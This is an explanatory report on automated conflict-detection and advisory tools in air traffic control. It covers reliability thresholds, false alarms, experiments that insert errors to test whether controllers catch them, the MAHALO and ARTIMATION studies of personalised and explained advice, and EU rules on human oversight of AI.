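For example, if controllers catch 90 per cent of conflicts unaided but only half of those the aid misses, r must exceed 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.80, for the aid to improve detection. At 0.80, the aid catches 80 conflicts in 100 and the controller catches 10 of the other 20, for a total of 90, the same as with no aid. An aid that catches 95 per cent would raise the total to 97.5, and one that catches 70 per cent would lower it to 85.

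The table gives the share an aid must catch for other invented values.

| Controller unaided (m) | Catches 80% of the aid's misses | Catches 50% | Catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Any aid helps | 20% | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 80% | 87.5% |
| 98% | 90% | 96% | 97.5% |

Good controllers need a much better aid than beginners do, because they have more to lose by searching less.

It is optimistic to assume that controllers resolve every flagged conflict. If they resolve only a share a of them, the condition becomes ra + (1 − r)f > m. With a at 0.95 and the other values as before, the aid must catch 89 per cent of conflicts instead of 80. With a at 0.90, even a perfect aid would bring no gain, since controllers would resolve 90 per cent of conflicts with or without it. Controllers may learn to dismiss alerts after false alarms, which would lower a.

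The values of m and f must also come from comparable conflicts. An aid may miss mainly difficult conflicts, such as those involving an aircraft whose climb rate changes. Controllers might then catch only half of the conflicts it misses because these are hard to see, even if they do not rely on the aid at all. The formula covers only detection, and an aid that does not change how many conflicts are detected may still reduce workload or give earlier warning.

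*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the FAA, pooled 34 comparisons from 12 studies of imperfect automation to estimate how reliable automation must be to improve performance. The tasks ranged from baggage screening to flying drones. On average, automation began to help when it was right about 65 per cent of the time, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 per cent. Unlike r, this measure also counts the times an aid correctly stays silent.

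The average is a weak guide for air traffic control. Only two of the 12 studies found that automation made performance worse. Both came from the same research group, and without them there would have been no threshold to estimate. Most participants were also not experts in the task. Rein and colleagues warned that experienced controllers, who already perform well, might be harmed even by an aid that is right 80 or 90 per cent of the time. The table above shows why that is plausible.

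Only one of the 12 studies concerned air traffic control, and it tested two kinds of error with certified controllers. An aid that missed a third of conflicts but raised no false alarms made almost no difference to performance. An aid that caught every conflict, but whose alerts were false one time in four, improved performance moderately. For these controllers at least, false alarms seem to have reduced the aid's benefit less than misses did.

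### Newer experiments

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, examined the effects of automating more of a controller's task. They trained 204 students on a simplified radar task and gave each three 30-minute scenarios, typically with eight aircraft on screen. Half the students had an aid that highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same level on converging paths, leaving the student to judge which pairs would actually conflict. The other half had an aid that resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher.

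The scenarios contained 30 conflicts and 18 near misses, pairs of aircraft that came close without losing separation. Both aids failed on the same six conflicts. Students caught these about equally often with either aid, but those whose aid normally resolved conflicts by itself took 12.1 seconds longer. An aircraft flying at 510 knots covers 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the usual separation. But students with the highlighting aid intervened more often between aircraft that were not in conflict.

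Every three minutes, the students rated their workload, fatigue and trust in the aid from 1 to 10. For each point that a student's workload rating rose above their own average, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict the aid had missed. They were 1.40 times less likely to do so for each point of fatigue above their average, and 1.36 times more likely for each point of trust. In an earlier experiment by the same group, however, greater trust was associated with slower responses. Trust can rise because someone has stopped checking an aid or because they have learned when it fails, so assessors can't use a trust questionnaire to measure overreliance.

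One remedy is to provide both kinds of aid, so that highlighting can reveal a conflict that the automatic resolution missed. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) tested this combination in another air traffic simulation. Reliable highlighting helped people notice when the automatic resolution failed. When the highlighting failed as well, more people missed the conflict than when they had no highlighting, apparently because they relied on it to show them where to look. Two aids that use the same trajectory predictions are likely to fail together, as the British flight-plan system and its backup did.

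The main aim of *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (Borghini, Latrach and colleagues, 2026) was to relate brain signals to performance. Twenty professional controllers at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse handled dense en-route traffic, with more than 15 aircraft at a time and up to three simultaneous conflicts. They worked for eight minutes with extra automation, eight with tools like those in current use, and eight with the extra automation back but malfunctioning. During the malfunctions, a conflict solver marked aircraft as managed when it had not resolved the conflict, and a detection tool displayed incoherent conflicts.

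The researchers found no significant difference in performance between the three phases. This does not necessarily contradict Metzger and Parasuraman, because the two studies measured different things. Borghini and colleagues did not report how many conflicts the controllers missed. Their performance index divided an expert's rating of the controller by the controller's own rating, then divided the result by the time the controller took to answer a pop-up question. If the expert and the controller both lowered their ratings from 4 to 2 and the response time did not change, the index would stay the same. The expert's ratings alone did not differ significantly either, but with usable data from only 17 controllers, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It is therefore weak evidence that professionals perform as well when an aid fails.

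### Why most alerts about rare conflicts are false

Even an accurate aid raises many false alarms if conflicts are rare. Suppose that 1 per cent of aircraft pairs are in conflict, and that an aid catches 95 per cent of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Among 10,000 pairs there are 100 conflicts, of which it flags 95. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless pairs. Only 95 of its 590 alerts are real, or about 16 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

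P(conflict given alert) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

Catching every conflict would raise this share to only 17 per cent, whereas cutting the wrongly flagged share from 5 to 1 per cent would raise it to 49 per cent. So designers who want controllers to believe alerts gain most by reducing false alarms, provided the aid doesn't miss more conflicts as a result.

The figures above are invented, but Rein and colleagues found a similar pattern in the FAA's conflict probe, which predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. They used simulations based on recorded traffic around Washington. Because controllers had already resolved most of the real conflicts, engineers shifted the timing of flights to create new ones. The baseline version caught about 92 per cent of conflicts in time and wrongly flagged about 8 per cent of the aircraft pairs that were not in conflict, yet only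 about 10 per cent of its alerts were real. These rates imply that roughly 1 in 100 of the pairs examined was in conflict. The best experimental settings reduced the ratio of false to real alerts from about 9:1 to 4:1.

Overall accuracy hides this problem. With the best settings, the probe classified 96 per cent of aircraft pairs around Washington correctly, but the analysts had included every pair that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other. Many of those pairs would not have concerned a controller, and each one for which the probe raised no alert counted as a correct answer. When the analysts excluded cases where it correctly raised no alert, its best score was 19 per cent. In the invented example, an aid that never raised an alert would be right 99 per cent of the time. The share of alerts that are real avoids this problem because it counts only cases where the aid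 raised an alert.

Some exclusions can also make an aid look better than it is. In a similar analysis of Chicago traffic, the share of alerts that were real rose from 12 to about 24 per cent when engineers applied new rules for deciding whether a flight was on its route. The rules removed encounters in which an aircraft was well off its route. Excluding these encounters is reasonable when judging the prediction software, but controllers still have to separate those aircraft, for instance when crews leave their routes to avoid thunderstorms.

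A false alarm can still be useful. Two aircraft that will pass 6 nautical miles apart at the same level are not in conflict under a 5-mile rule, but many controllers would want to watch them. Rein and colleagues proposed asking controllers which of these encounters they would want to know about. At the time, the probe's alerts appeared only on the planner's side of the workstation, and controllers generally thought too many were false or a nuisance to show them to the radar controller.

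### Whether false alarms teach controllers to ignore real ones

People in other fields, including health care, respond less well to real alarms after many false ones. Investigators have also partly blamed this "cry wolf" effect for some aircraft collisions, according to *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), the journal version of a field study by Wickens, Rice and colleagues. The study used records of real traffic, so the alarms and the controllers' experience of them were real.

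The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), analysed radar tracks around 497 short-term conflict alerts at five American facilities. It determined whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long the change took, and whether the aircraft lost separation. Forty-seven per cent of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missing or late responses to true alerts, or more losses of separation.

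Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared, which may explain the finding. If they have already found a conflict, it hardly matters whether they believe the alert. The finding is reassuring about a safety net that backs up controllers who look for conflicts themselves. It is much less reassuring about an aid meant to find conflicts for them, because they would then depend on its alerts.

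A comparison of five facilities also has little power to detect a modest effect. The facilities may have differed in traffic, staffing and experience, and any of these differences could have hidden the effect of false alerts.

Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts in American en-route centres were nuisance alerts, as were 44 per cent of those in terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports. They based these estimates on how long alerts lasted and on how often and when controllers responded. The study that reported 47 per cent classified alerts differently, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show that one group of centres performed worse.

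*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a far more extreme case. Experts reviewed 315 short-term conflict alerts that a system for West African upper airspace had generated over 11 months, and judged 313 of them false. Two real alerts in almost a year were too few to show whether controllers had learned to ignore the alerts. To find out, assessors would have to insert real conflicts into a simulation with just as many false alerts.

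### Few people, many failures and students

These experiments have obvious weaknesses, and each has consequences for how to read the results.

Small samples make f uncertain. Suppose 20 controllers each face one conflict that the aid misses, and 10 of them catch it. The best estimate of f is 50 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 30 to 70. If controllers catch 90 per cent of conflicts unaided, the aid would have to catch 86 per cent for controllers using it to do as well if f is 30 per cent, but only 67 per cent if f is 70. A study of this size can reveal a large drop in detection but can't settle whether an aid is good enough. Researchers can collect more data by giving each controller several missed conflicts, but after the first one the controller knows that the aid can fail and will probably watch it more closely.

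The aids in experiments also fail unrealistically often. In Griffiths and colleagues' experiment, the students met a failure every 15 minutes on average. A much more reliable aid would give researchers too few failures to study. At that experiment's rate of 20 conflicts an hour, an aid that missed 1 conflict in 1,000 would fail only once in 50 hours of simulation. Frequent failures probably keep people alert, so controllers who have used a dependable aid for months may handle a failure worse than participants did. But controllers in service also have time to learn where an aid is weak, and Rein and colleagues expected training about an aid's strengths and weaknesses to improve performance. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so safety calculations for an aid that rarely fails shouldn't use unadjusted results from one that often does.

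Relying on students is the most serious problem in estimating m and f. Students start with less skill, so m is lower and an aid more easily improves on it. They also lack habits such as the regular scan, which may protect controllers when an aid gives no alert. Experiments with students are better for comparing designs, because researchers can recruit hundreds of them and hold everything else constant. Professionals would probably also respond more slowly with automation that acts by itself, though perhaps not by the same amount. Metzger and Parasuraman's result supports this, since even experienced controllers did worse on the conflict that the aid missed. Estimates of m and f for a particular tool still have to come from the controllers who will use it.

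### Inserting errors into a simulation

To measure f, assessors have to make the aid fail, because a simulation in which it always works provides no data on f, however many controllers take part. Assessors can also introduce errors into the information that controllers see. In *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats* (2026), eight experienced Swedish controllers took a half-day training course on recognising cyberattacks that exploit weaknesses in ADS-B, the system by which aircraft broadcast their positions.

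Assessors need to choose errors that the real tool could make. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, lists several for air traffic control, including incorrect input, incorrect predictions, and a resolution that creates a new conflict or ignores something the controller knows. The malfunction in Toulouse, where the display marked a conflict as managed when it wasn't, is another example.

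| Error to insert | Example | What counts as catching it |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect input | The aid uses an old cleared level | The controller corrects the entry or separates the aircraft |
| Missed conflict | The aid leaves a converging pair unmarked | The controller acts while a normal instruction still works |
| Harmful advisory | A climb solves one conflict and creates another | The controller rejects or changes the advisory |
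| Missing information | The aid proposes a level that the next sector has just refused by telephone | The controller rejects or changes the advisory |
| False confirmation | The display shows a conflict as managed, but neither aircraft changes course, speed or level | The controller notices and resolves it |

For missed conflicts, a workable design might use 24 controllers and 12 test conflicts. Each controller faces four conflicts with no aid, four that the aid flags and four that it misses. The assessors rotate the conflicts between groups of controllers, so every conflict appears equally often in each condition. This gives m, a and f for the same conflicts, so a hard conflict can't make the aid look worse than it is. New callsigns and rotated maps make controllers less likely to recognise a conflict from a colleague's description.

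With only those test conflicts, the aid would miss half the conflicts controllers see while using it, and they would soon stop trusting it. Adding 32 ordinary conflicts that it flags correctly lowers the failure rate to 4 in 40. At 20 conflicts an hour, the aided part would take two hours. The 24 controllers would produce 96 observations for estimating f, giving a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way if f is near 50 per cent. The margin would be somewhat wider if results from the same controller are similar, as they tend to be.

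The first failure should come late, after the controller has had time to get used to an aid that works, and assessors should report it separately from the others. It most closely resembles a failure in service. If controllers catch 40 per cent of the aid's first misses and 80 per cent of later ones, an average of 70 per cent would hide that difference. Controllers should know beforehand that the aid can make mistakes, as they would at work, but not when to expect them.

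The scenarios should also include pairs of aircraft that pass close together but stay safely separated. Otherwise a controller could score perfectly by turning every pair that looked doubtful, which in real traffic would add workload and might create new conflicts.

Assessors also have to decide whether to leave the short-term conflict alert on. Switching it off makes the simulation less realistic, but leaving it on may reveal the missed conflict just before separation is lost. One solution is to leave it on, count a conflict as caught only if the controller acts before the alert sounds, and record separately any conflict resolved after the alert. The time of each action also shows how much margin remained.

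The same approach would work for other tools, including ISA, the runway sequencing assistant for Alicante, whose errors have not been tested. Assessors could also test whether explanations help by inserting the same errors with and without an explanation and comparing how many the controllers catch.

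## The MAHALO and ARTIMATION experiments on advice and explanations

An advisory proposes how to resolve a conflict, whereas an alert only points it out. The controller has to judge whether the proposal will work, often with a different solution already in mind. Designers can make that judgement easier by having the tool propose what the controller would probably have done, or show the reasoning behind its proposal. Two SESAR projects, MAHALO and ARTIMATION, tested these ideas with controllers and published their main results between 2022 and 2024.

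### How MAHALO produced its advice

MAHALO varied conformance, which is how closely advice matches a controller's own way of solving conflicts, and transparency, which is how much of the reasoning behind the advice the display shows. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues, 2022) reports on 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. Two were excluded because of data errors, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

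The controllers first solved 36 short conflicts by hand, six versions of each of six scenarios. In each conflict, two aircraft at the same level were heading for the same point. The researchers rotated the map between versions so that the controllers would not recognise repeated scenarios.

They then built a hybrid system from two kinds of machine learning. One part, a neural network, learned from the controllers' solutions. Its input was an image of a solution-space diagram, which plots the headings and speeds available to an aircraft and shades those that would bring it too close to another aircraft. The network matched each image to a label such as "turn aircraft A right by 11 to 15 degrees". Trained on 720 solutions for the Italian simulation and 1,296 for the Swedish one, it produced "group" advice that resembled what an average controller would do.

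The other part used reinforcement learning, in which software improves its score by trial and error. It adjusted an existing algorithm that treats each aircraft as repelled by other aircraft and attracted to its destination. The resulting "optimised" advice kept aircraft separated with as little detour as possible, regardless of controllers' preferences.

The researchers had meant to train one network per controller to give "personal" advice, but six solutions to each scenario were too few for stable learning. Instead, they built the advice from consistent patterns in each controller's solutions. MAHALO therefore shows how controllers respond to an approximation of their own style, but not whether a machine can learn that style. Even the approximation was difficult, because only a few controllers solved the same conflict the same way every time. Most varied which aircraft they turned, in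 which direction and by how much.

The display had three levels of transparency. The lowest showed only a line for the proposed heading. The middle level added the solution-space diagram, and the highest added a sentence that explained the solution and gave the distance at which the two aircraft would pass.

### Results in Italy and Sweden

Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and proposed a turn for each conflict. They completed 18 runs, one for each combination of three kinds of advice, three displays and two conflicts, in which the aircraft crossed at 68 or 134 degrees. They could accept a proposal, "nudge" it by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its level. In Sweden they could also reject the proposal and work with the other aircraft. After each response, they rated how much they agreed with the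 advice, how similar it was to their own solution and how well they understood it. They rated their workload after each run.

| Conflict | Agreement with the advice | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | Optimised higher than personal or group | Controllers mostly accepted optimised advice unchanged and nudged the rest |
| Italy, 134° | Depended on the display: more explanation raised agreement with group advice and lowered it for the other two | Workload rose as conformance fell, but no two kinds of advice differed significantly |
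| Sweden, 68° | Personal and optimised higher than group | Controllers responded faster to personal than to group advice |
| Sweden, 134° | Personal and group higher than optimised | Controllers often nudged or adjusted optimised advice |

No kind of advice did best in every case. The Italian result for the 68-degree conflict is weak evidence against personalisation, because those controllers rated the optimised advice as more similar to their own solutions than the personal advice. The personalisation had failed in that case, and controllers still favoured the advice that seemed most like their own. However, they gave both ratings right after responding, so some may have called advice similar because they had just accepted it.

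"Optimised" also meant different things at the two sites. In Italy the optimised advice arrived 20 seconds into the scenario, with a target distance of about 7 nautical miles between the aircraft as they passed. In Sweden it arrived after more than 90 seconds, with a target of about 10.5 nautical miles. Early advice may reach controllers before they have settled on a plan, which could explain part of the difference. The project's *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) recommends giving advice before the controller has decided what to do.

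Transparency had no significant overall effect on any measure, though controllers tended to respond less favourably when the display explained more. Westin and colleagues suggest that an explanation lets controllers see how far the proposed passing distance is from the one they prefer. To check this, they split the controllers at each site in half by how close their usual distance was to that of the optimised advice. In the Italian 134-degree conflict with the fullest explanation, the closer half typically left the passing distance unchanged, while the other half typically changed it by 2.6 miles.

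That pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Seven measures, three displays and four conflicts give 84 comparisons between the halves, and about four of them would be significant by chance. Eleven were significant, ten in the expected direction. This is more than chance would produce, but the measures overlap, so several of the eleven may reflect the same few controllers.

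Transparency's lack of effect is also weak evidence that explanations don't matter. The samples were small, and experienced controllers may need little help to understand a conflict between two aircraft. The explanation mainly covered the distance the advice aimed for, without giving a reason to prefer that distance.

The experiment tells us little about safety, because none of its seven measures recorded losses of separation and it varied the style of the advice without making any of it deliberately wrong. One result does show that acceptance and safety margins are only loosely related. In the Swedish 134-degree conflict with the fullest explanation, controllers who changed the optimised advice generally brought the aircraft closer together, by a median of 3.2 miles in the half whose preferences differed more. Accepting the advice would have kept a larger margin but made the detour longer.

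### ARTIMATION's three displays

ARTIMATION kept the source of the advice constant and compared ways of presenting it. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2024) generated the advice with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with many candidate sets of flight paths, scores them, keeps mostly the best, and combines and alters those to make the next generation. The score depended on how long any conflict lasted, how far the aircraft flew and how many turns the controller would have to order.

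The "black box" display showed the final solution, with the instructions and their order marked along each path. The "heat map" added green areas where the algorithm had found safe paths and red areas where it had found conflicts, so controllers could see how long they could delay a turn. The "storyboard" showed the solution step by step, along with a less efficient alternative and the last solution that would still work if the controller delayed.

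The 21 participants were 11 experts, mostly instructors and former controllers, and 10 students about to leave training. For each conflict they watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one display for up to a minute, drew the solution they would use and filled in a questionnaire. Some conflicts were easy, while others had extra aircraft.

Participants found the black box, the display that explained least, more acceptable than the heat map or the storyboard, and they understood the solution better with it than with the storyboard. In the debriefings, all 11 experts preferred the black box, mainly because they could decide faster with it. Six of the ten students chose it for future use, three chose the heat map and one chose the storyboard. Trust did not differ significantly between the displays.

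Differences between the two groups were clearer. Students trusted the advice more than experts did, rated every display as more acceptable and thought the tools improved their situation awareness more. In the debriefings, experts tended to treat their own solution as the benchmark, while students gave the machine's solution equal standing. Some students said they doubted their own solution when the machine proposed a different one. Experts also objected to what the algorithm optimised. It tended to move few aircraft, whereas they sometimes move several so that no single flight bears the whole delay.

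The researchers also recorded brain activity with EEG. They subtracted the strength of alpha waves, a slow rhythm, over the left front of the head from that over the right, and treated a higher result as a sign that the person was drawn to the display. The result was highest for the heat map among students and for the storyboard among experts, although the experts had unanimously preferred the black box. Hurter and colleagues suggest that the signal reflected an immediate reaction, before the experts had considered how the display would work on the job. None of these differences was statistically significant, so chance could explain them equally well. A controller's first reaction to a display is also a poor guide to whether it helps them spot a bad solution.

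Participants worried that the heat map would hide traffic on the radar, and that the storyboard would hold a controller's attention on one conflict while others developed. They thought advice was of little use for two aircraft but might help with three or more. Hurter and colleagues recommend leaving explanations out when a decision is urgent and using them in training, in planning and after the event. These recommendations fit what participants said, but the experiment did not test any of those uses.

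### One conflict, two solutions

A simple conflict shows what each kind of advice gives the controller. Aircraft A is flying east and aircraft B north, at the same level and both at 480 knots. Each is 40 nautical miles from the point where their tracks cross, so they will meet there in five minutes. The controller can turn A to the right so that it passes behind B. For this geometry, if A turns by an angle θ when both aircraft are a distance d from the crossing, the closest they come is

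closest distance = √2 × d × sin(θ/2)

A turn of 15 degrees gives 7.4 miles and a turn of 20 degrees gives 9.8. If A then turns back towards an exit 40 miles beyond the crossing, the smaller turn adds about 20 seconds to its flight and the larger one almost 40. Suppose the optimiser proposes 15 degrees but this controller usually leaves about 10 miles. The personalised advice is then 20 degrees.

| Advice | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
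|---|---|---|
| Optimised, 15° | The turn looks tight. The controller has to estimate the distance and may add 5 degrees to be sure | The display gives 7.4 miles. The controller can see that the turn is legal but tighter than usual, and can decide whether 20 seconds are worth it |
| Personalised, 20° | The turn looks familiar, and the controller may accept it without checking | The display gives 9.8 miles, which confirms what the controller expected and takes time to read |

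MAHALO's researchers drew up a similar grid. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* calls advice with low conformance "stupid AI" if it is unexplained and "peculiar AI" if it is explained. Advice with high conformance is "confusing" without an explanation and "perfect" with one. The grid describes conforming advice as "doing the right thing", which assumes that the controller's own solution is right.

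It may not be. If this controller habitually waits until the aircraft are 25 miles from the crossing, the usual 20-degree turn leaves only 6.1 miles. Advice that copies this habit would always look normal to the controller and would reinforce the habit over the years.

The optimised advice also has a weakness, because it leaves less room for error. Suppose B has slowed to 420 knots but the tool still uses 480. The 15-degree turn would then leave 4.5 miles, a loss of separation, while the 20-degree turn would leave 7.2. Controllers add a margin partly because speeds and winds differ from predictions, and an optimiser that ignores such errors will treat that margin as unnecessary. An explanation that read "passes 7.4 miles behind B" would make the bad advice more convincing, but including the speed the tool assumed for B would give the controller a chance to notice the mistake.

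### Whether accepted advice is safer

Assessors need to measure separately how much good advice and how much bad advice controllers accept, because the overall acceptance rate combines the two. If 95 of 100 advisories are sound and 5 would cause a loss of separation, controllers using one design might accept 80 per cent of the sound ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones, or 77 in all. With another design, they might accept 95 per cent of the sound ones and 80 per cent of the bad ones, or about 94. The second design has a much higher acceptance rate, but controllers using it follow four dangerous advisories instead of one. Refusing sound advice does less harm, because a competent controller will usually resolve the conflict another way.

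Neither project deliberately included bad advice, so neither can distinguish the two shares. Hurter and colleagues report a strong correlation between acceptance and "human performance", but they built the performance score from participants' ratings of things like usability, trust and whether the tool would improve their work. People who liked the tool rated it highly on several questions, and we can't infer from this that they separated aircraft any better.

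An older experiment did include faults. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design*, asked 16 participants to supervise automated advice that sometimes relied on wrong aircraft positions. When an aircraft's broadcast position was several miles off, the participants' solution-space diagram drew that aircraft's blocked zone in the wrong place and left a gap that falsely looked safe. Showing more explicitly which aircraft each zone belonged to helped participants find and diagnose these faults in complex traffic. It also seems to have encouraged them to take over from the automation whether or not there was a fault, so an assessor who measured only acceptance would probably have preferred the less explicit display, which was worse at revealing faults.

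Taking over adds workload, and a controller who overrides sound advice may choose a worse solution. The experiment shows why an assessor should record responses to sound and faulty advice separately. CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* reports that MAHALO's controllers were less enthusiastic about acting on every proposal without first inspecting it. That reluctance is useful when a tool is unproven.

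### The case for advice that looks familiar

There is still a good argument for personalised advice, because a tool that controllers ignore brings no benefit and they never learn when it is reliable. In an earlier project called MUFASA, which Westin and colleagues summarise, researchers showed 16 controllers disguised replays of their own solutions, presented as a machine's advice. The controllers accepted these more often, agreed with them more and responded faster than they did with other advice. This tested conformance more cleanly than MAHALO did because the advice was the controller's own solution.

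Familiar advice may also be safer to supervise. One ARTIMATION participant was reluctant to accept someone else's solution because he might not be able to recover quickly if it went wrong. A controller who would have chosen the same turn already knows what should happen next and will notice sooner if it doesn't. Familiar advice is quicker to check, which matters most when the controller is busy.

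These advantages depend on the controller checking, and familiarity makes checking feel less necessary. Cocchioni and colleagues also warn that a system mimicking one controller may perform worse overall, and they recommend testing personalised tools against performance targets. Personalisation would cause practical problems too, because a sector's planner and executive may prefer different margins, and the next shift would take over traffic shaped by somebody else's preferences.

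A compromise is to personalise only what can safely vary. Westin and colleagues propose letting controllers adjust the separation margin of an otherwise optimised system. A designer could set a minimum, such as 7 miles, and let each controller choose a larger distance. The tool would apply a controller's preference for 10 miles but would not copy a habit of acting late. Much of the rest could follow rules that controllers already share. A study of controllers in seven countries, which Hurter and colleagues cite, found that they generally agree on principles such as solving easy conflicts first and moving as few aircraft as possible. It also identified 11 strategies that controllers never use.

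Newer work suggests that these shared standards matter a good deal. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers thought aloud while watching two software agents handle simulated traffic. The display marked the aircraft that had influenced each decision. This let the controllers see that one agent had taken into account a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one at only 12 knots, or a mile every five minutes, which they considered irrelevant. They also couldn't understand why the agent kept another aircraft on an assigned heading when it could have resumed its own route.

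The explanations helped these controllers find fault with the agents, and seeing an agent repeat a mistake lowered their trust further. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may distrust an agent that is both transparent and safe if its work falls short of their professional standards. The findings are preliminary, and the controllers only watched the agents rather than working with them. Still, the controllers applied standards they expected any competent colleague to meet, so a tool could meet them without a model of each person.

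### A path planner built for inspection

MAHALO and ARTIMATION mostly added explanations to solutions that an algorithm had already found. *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) builds the planner itself around a picture that controllers can read. Solution-space displays are already in service. The control centre in Maastricht, which handles up to 5,500 flights a day, introduced one called LORD in March 2024 (TU Delft, 2024). It shows safe and unsafe options and leaves the choice to the controller. These displays generally support simple manoeuvres, such as a detour through a single point, and don't necessarily lead to efficient routes. Zou, Lyu and Borst's planner searches for routes with several turns.

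It divides the airspace into a grid. From the aircraft's position, it works out which grid points the aircraft can reach in a straight line without passing within 5 miles of another aircraft, entering closed airspace, turning more than 60 degrees or arriving more than five minutes late. For each reachable point n it calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g is the flying time to that point and h is the time from there straight to the exit. The planner continues from the point with the lowest total and repeats the process until it reaches the exit. A controller can display the branches it explored, the points it could reach and the zones that blocked the others. If the planner sends an aircraft the long way round, the controller can look for the zone that closed the short way and see which aircraft caused it.

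Zou and colleagues tested six versions in a simulation of a Dutch sector, with up to 20 aircraft entering at once at the same level. They ran 50 random traffic scenarios, each with and without a no-fly zone. The fastest version took an average of 3.2 milliseconds per aircraft and found a conflict-free path for 98.95 per cent of them, with a mean delay of 15 seconds on those paths. Limiting detours to a single turning point reduced the success rate to 91.25 per cent. The most successful version reached 99.65 per cent but took 216 milliseconds, more than twice the researchers' 100-millisecond target for trying out alternatives without a noticeable wait.

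The planner can also trade delay for separation, which is the preference that mattered most in MAHALO. A weight w, between 0 and 1, sets the balance:

cost = w × (delay / maximum delay) + (1 − w) × (minimum separation / actual separation)

With two aircraft, reducing w from 1 to 0.2 in one version raised the average separation from 36 to 43 miles and the delay from 5 to 23 seconds. With 20 aircraft, separation rose only from 39 to 41 miles, while the delay rose from 13 to 74 seconds. The averages include pairs of aircraft that were never near each other, so they are a poor measure of the closest encounters.

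The tests involved no controllers. Zou and colleagues distinguish an algorithm that people can inspect from one that they understand, and leave testing whether people understand theirs to future experiments. The planner also assumes that aircraft fly at constant speeds on a single level and that predictions are exact, so it would be wrong about the slowed aircraft in the example above, as any other tool would, unless the controller had added a buffer. The fast version keeps only one way of arriving at each point, so a route may exist even when the display shows none.

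Experiments with related displays give some reason for optimism. In *Algorithmic transparency in path planning*, Zou and Borst (2025) showed 40 non-experts how path-planning algorithms worked, at six levels of detail. More detail generally improved their understanding and confidence, but some levels confused them when an algorithm behaved unexpectedly. *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control* found, with ten participants, that displaying the constraints behind an automated rerouting tool also improved understanding. Better understanding should help controllers catch errors, though neither experiment showed that it does.

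How much information a tool should display probably depends on the situation. Zou (2025), in *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, studied how people supervise automated drone routes. Under time pressure, the most useful information was how close a drone would come to an aircraft with people on board. When the routing failed, people generally wanted more information, including which constraints had changed and how the algorithm had searched. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) likewise reserves detailed conflict histories for training and validation, because they would burden controllers during routine work. ISA, the runway sequencing assistant for Alicante, has six levels of explanation.

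Showing the detail on request works only if controllers realise that something is wrong. In the example with the slowed aircraft, nothing about the 15-degree turn would prompt the controller to look further. The default display would need to include the predicted passing distance and flag any mismatch between the tool's assumed speed and the radar speed.

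## European rules on human-AI interaction in air traffic management

European law contains no detailed rules on how controllers and AI tools should interact, so for now designers decide, for example, whether an advisory tool shows the speeds it has assumed. EASA has proposed some rules and published guidance that goes further. An organisation that wants to use such a tool must still satisfy ordinary aviation law, which already covers people as well as equipment.

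### Law in force

Regulation (EU) 2017/373 governs the organisations that provide air traffic services. Before a provider changes its "functional system" (its procedures, staff and equipment), it must assess the safety of the change, including how the new element interacts with the rest of the system. A provider therefore can't rely on a supplier's accuracy figures alone. But the regulation doesn't specify how many wrong advisories controllers should catch or how to test this, so two providers could present very different evidence for the same tool. EASA lists this regulation among those it intends to amend for AI, along with the rules on controllers' licences and ground equipment.

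The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including requirements on risk management, data, transparency, accuracy and human oversight. Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system.

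These requirements reach air traffic control indirectly, through Article 108, which obliges the European Commission to take them into account when it writes aviation rules about AI systems that are safety components. This duty originally covered rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft, as Stroeve and colleagues explain. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, extended the duty to seven more articles of the main aviation regulation, including those on controllers' licences and training.

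The Commission has more freedom if it must take requirements into account than if it must copy them. The same amending law is stricter about machinery. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, new machinery rules must reflect the high-risk requirements and further articles, such as those on monitoring products after sale. These rules must apply by 2 August 2028. The new aviation paragraphs set no deadline and refer only to the high-risk requirements. Aviation has long had its own incident reporting, so the difference may be smaller in practice than the wording suggests.

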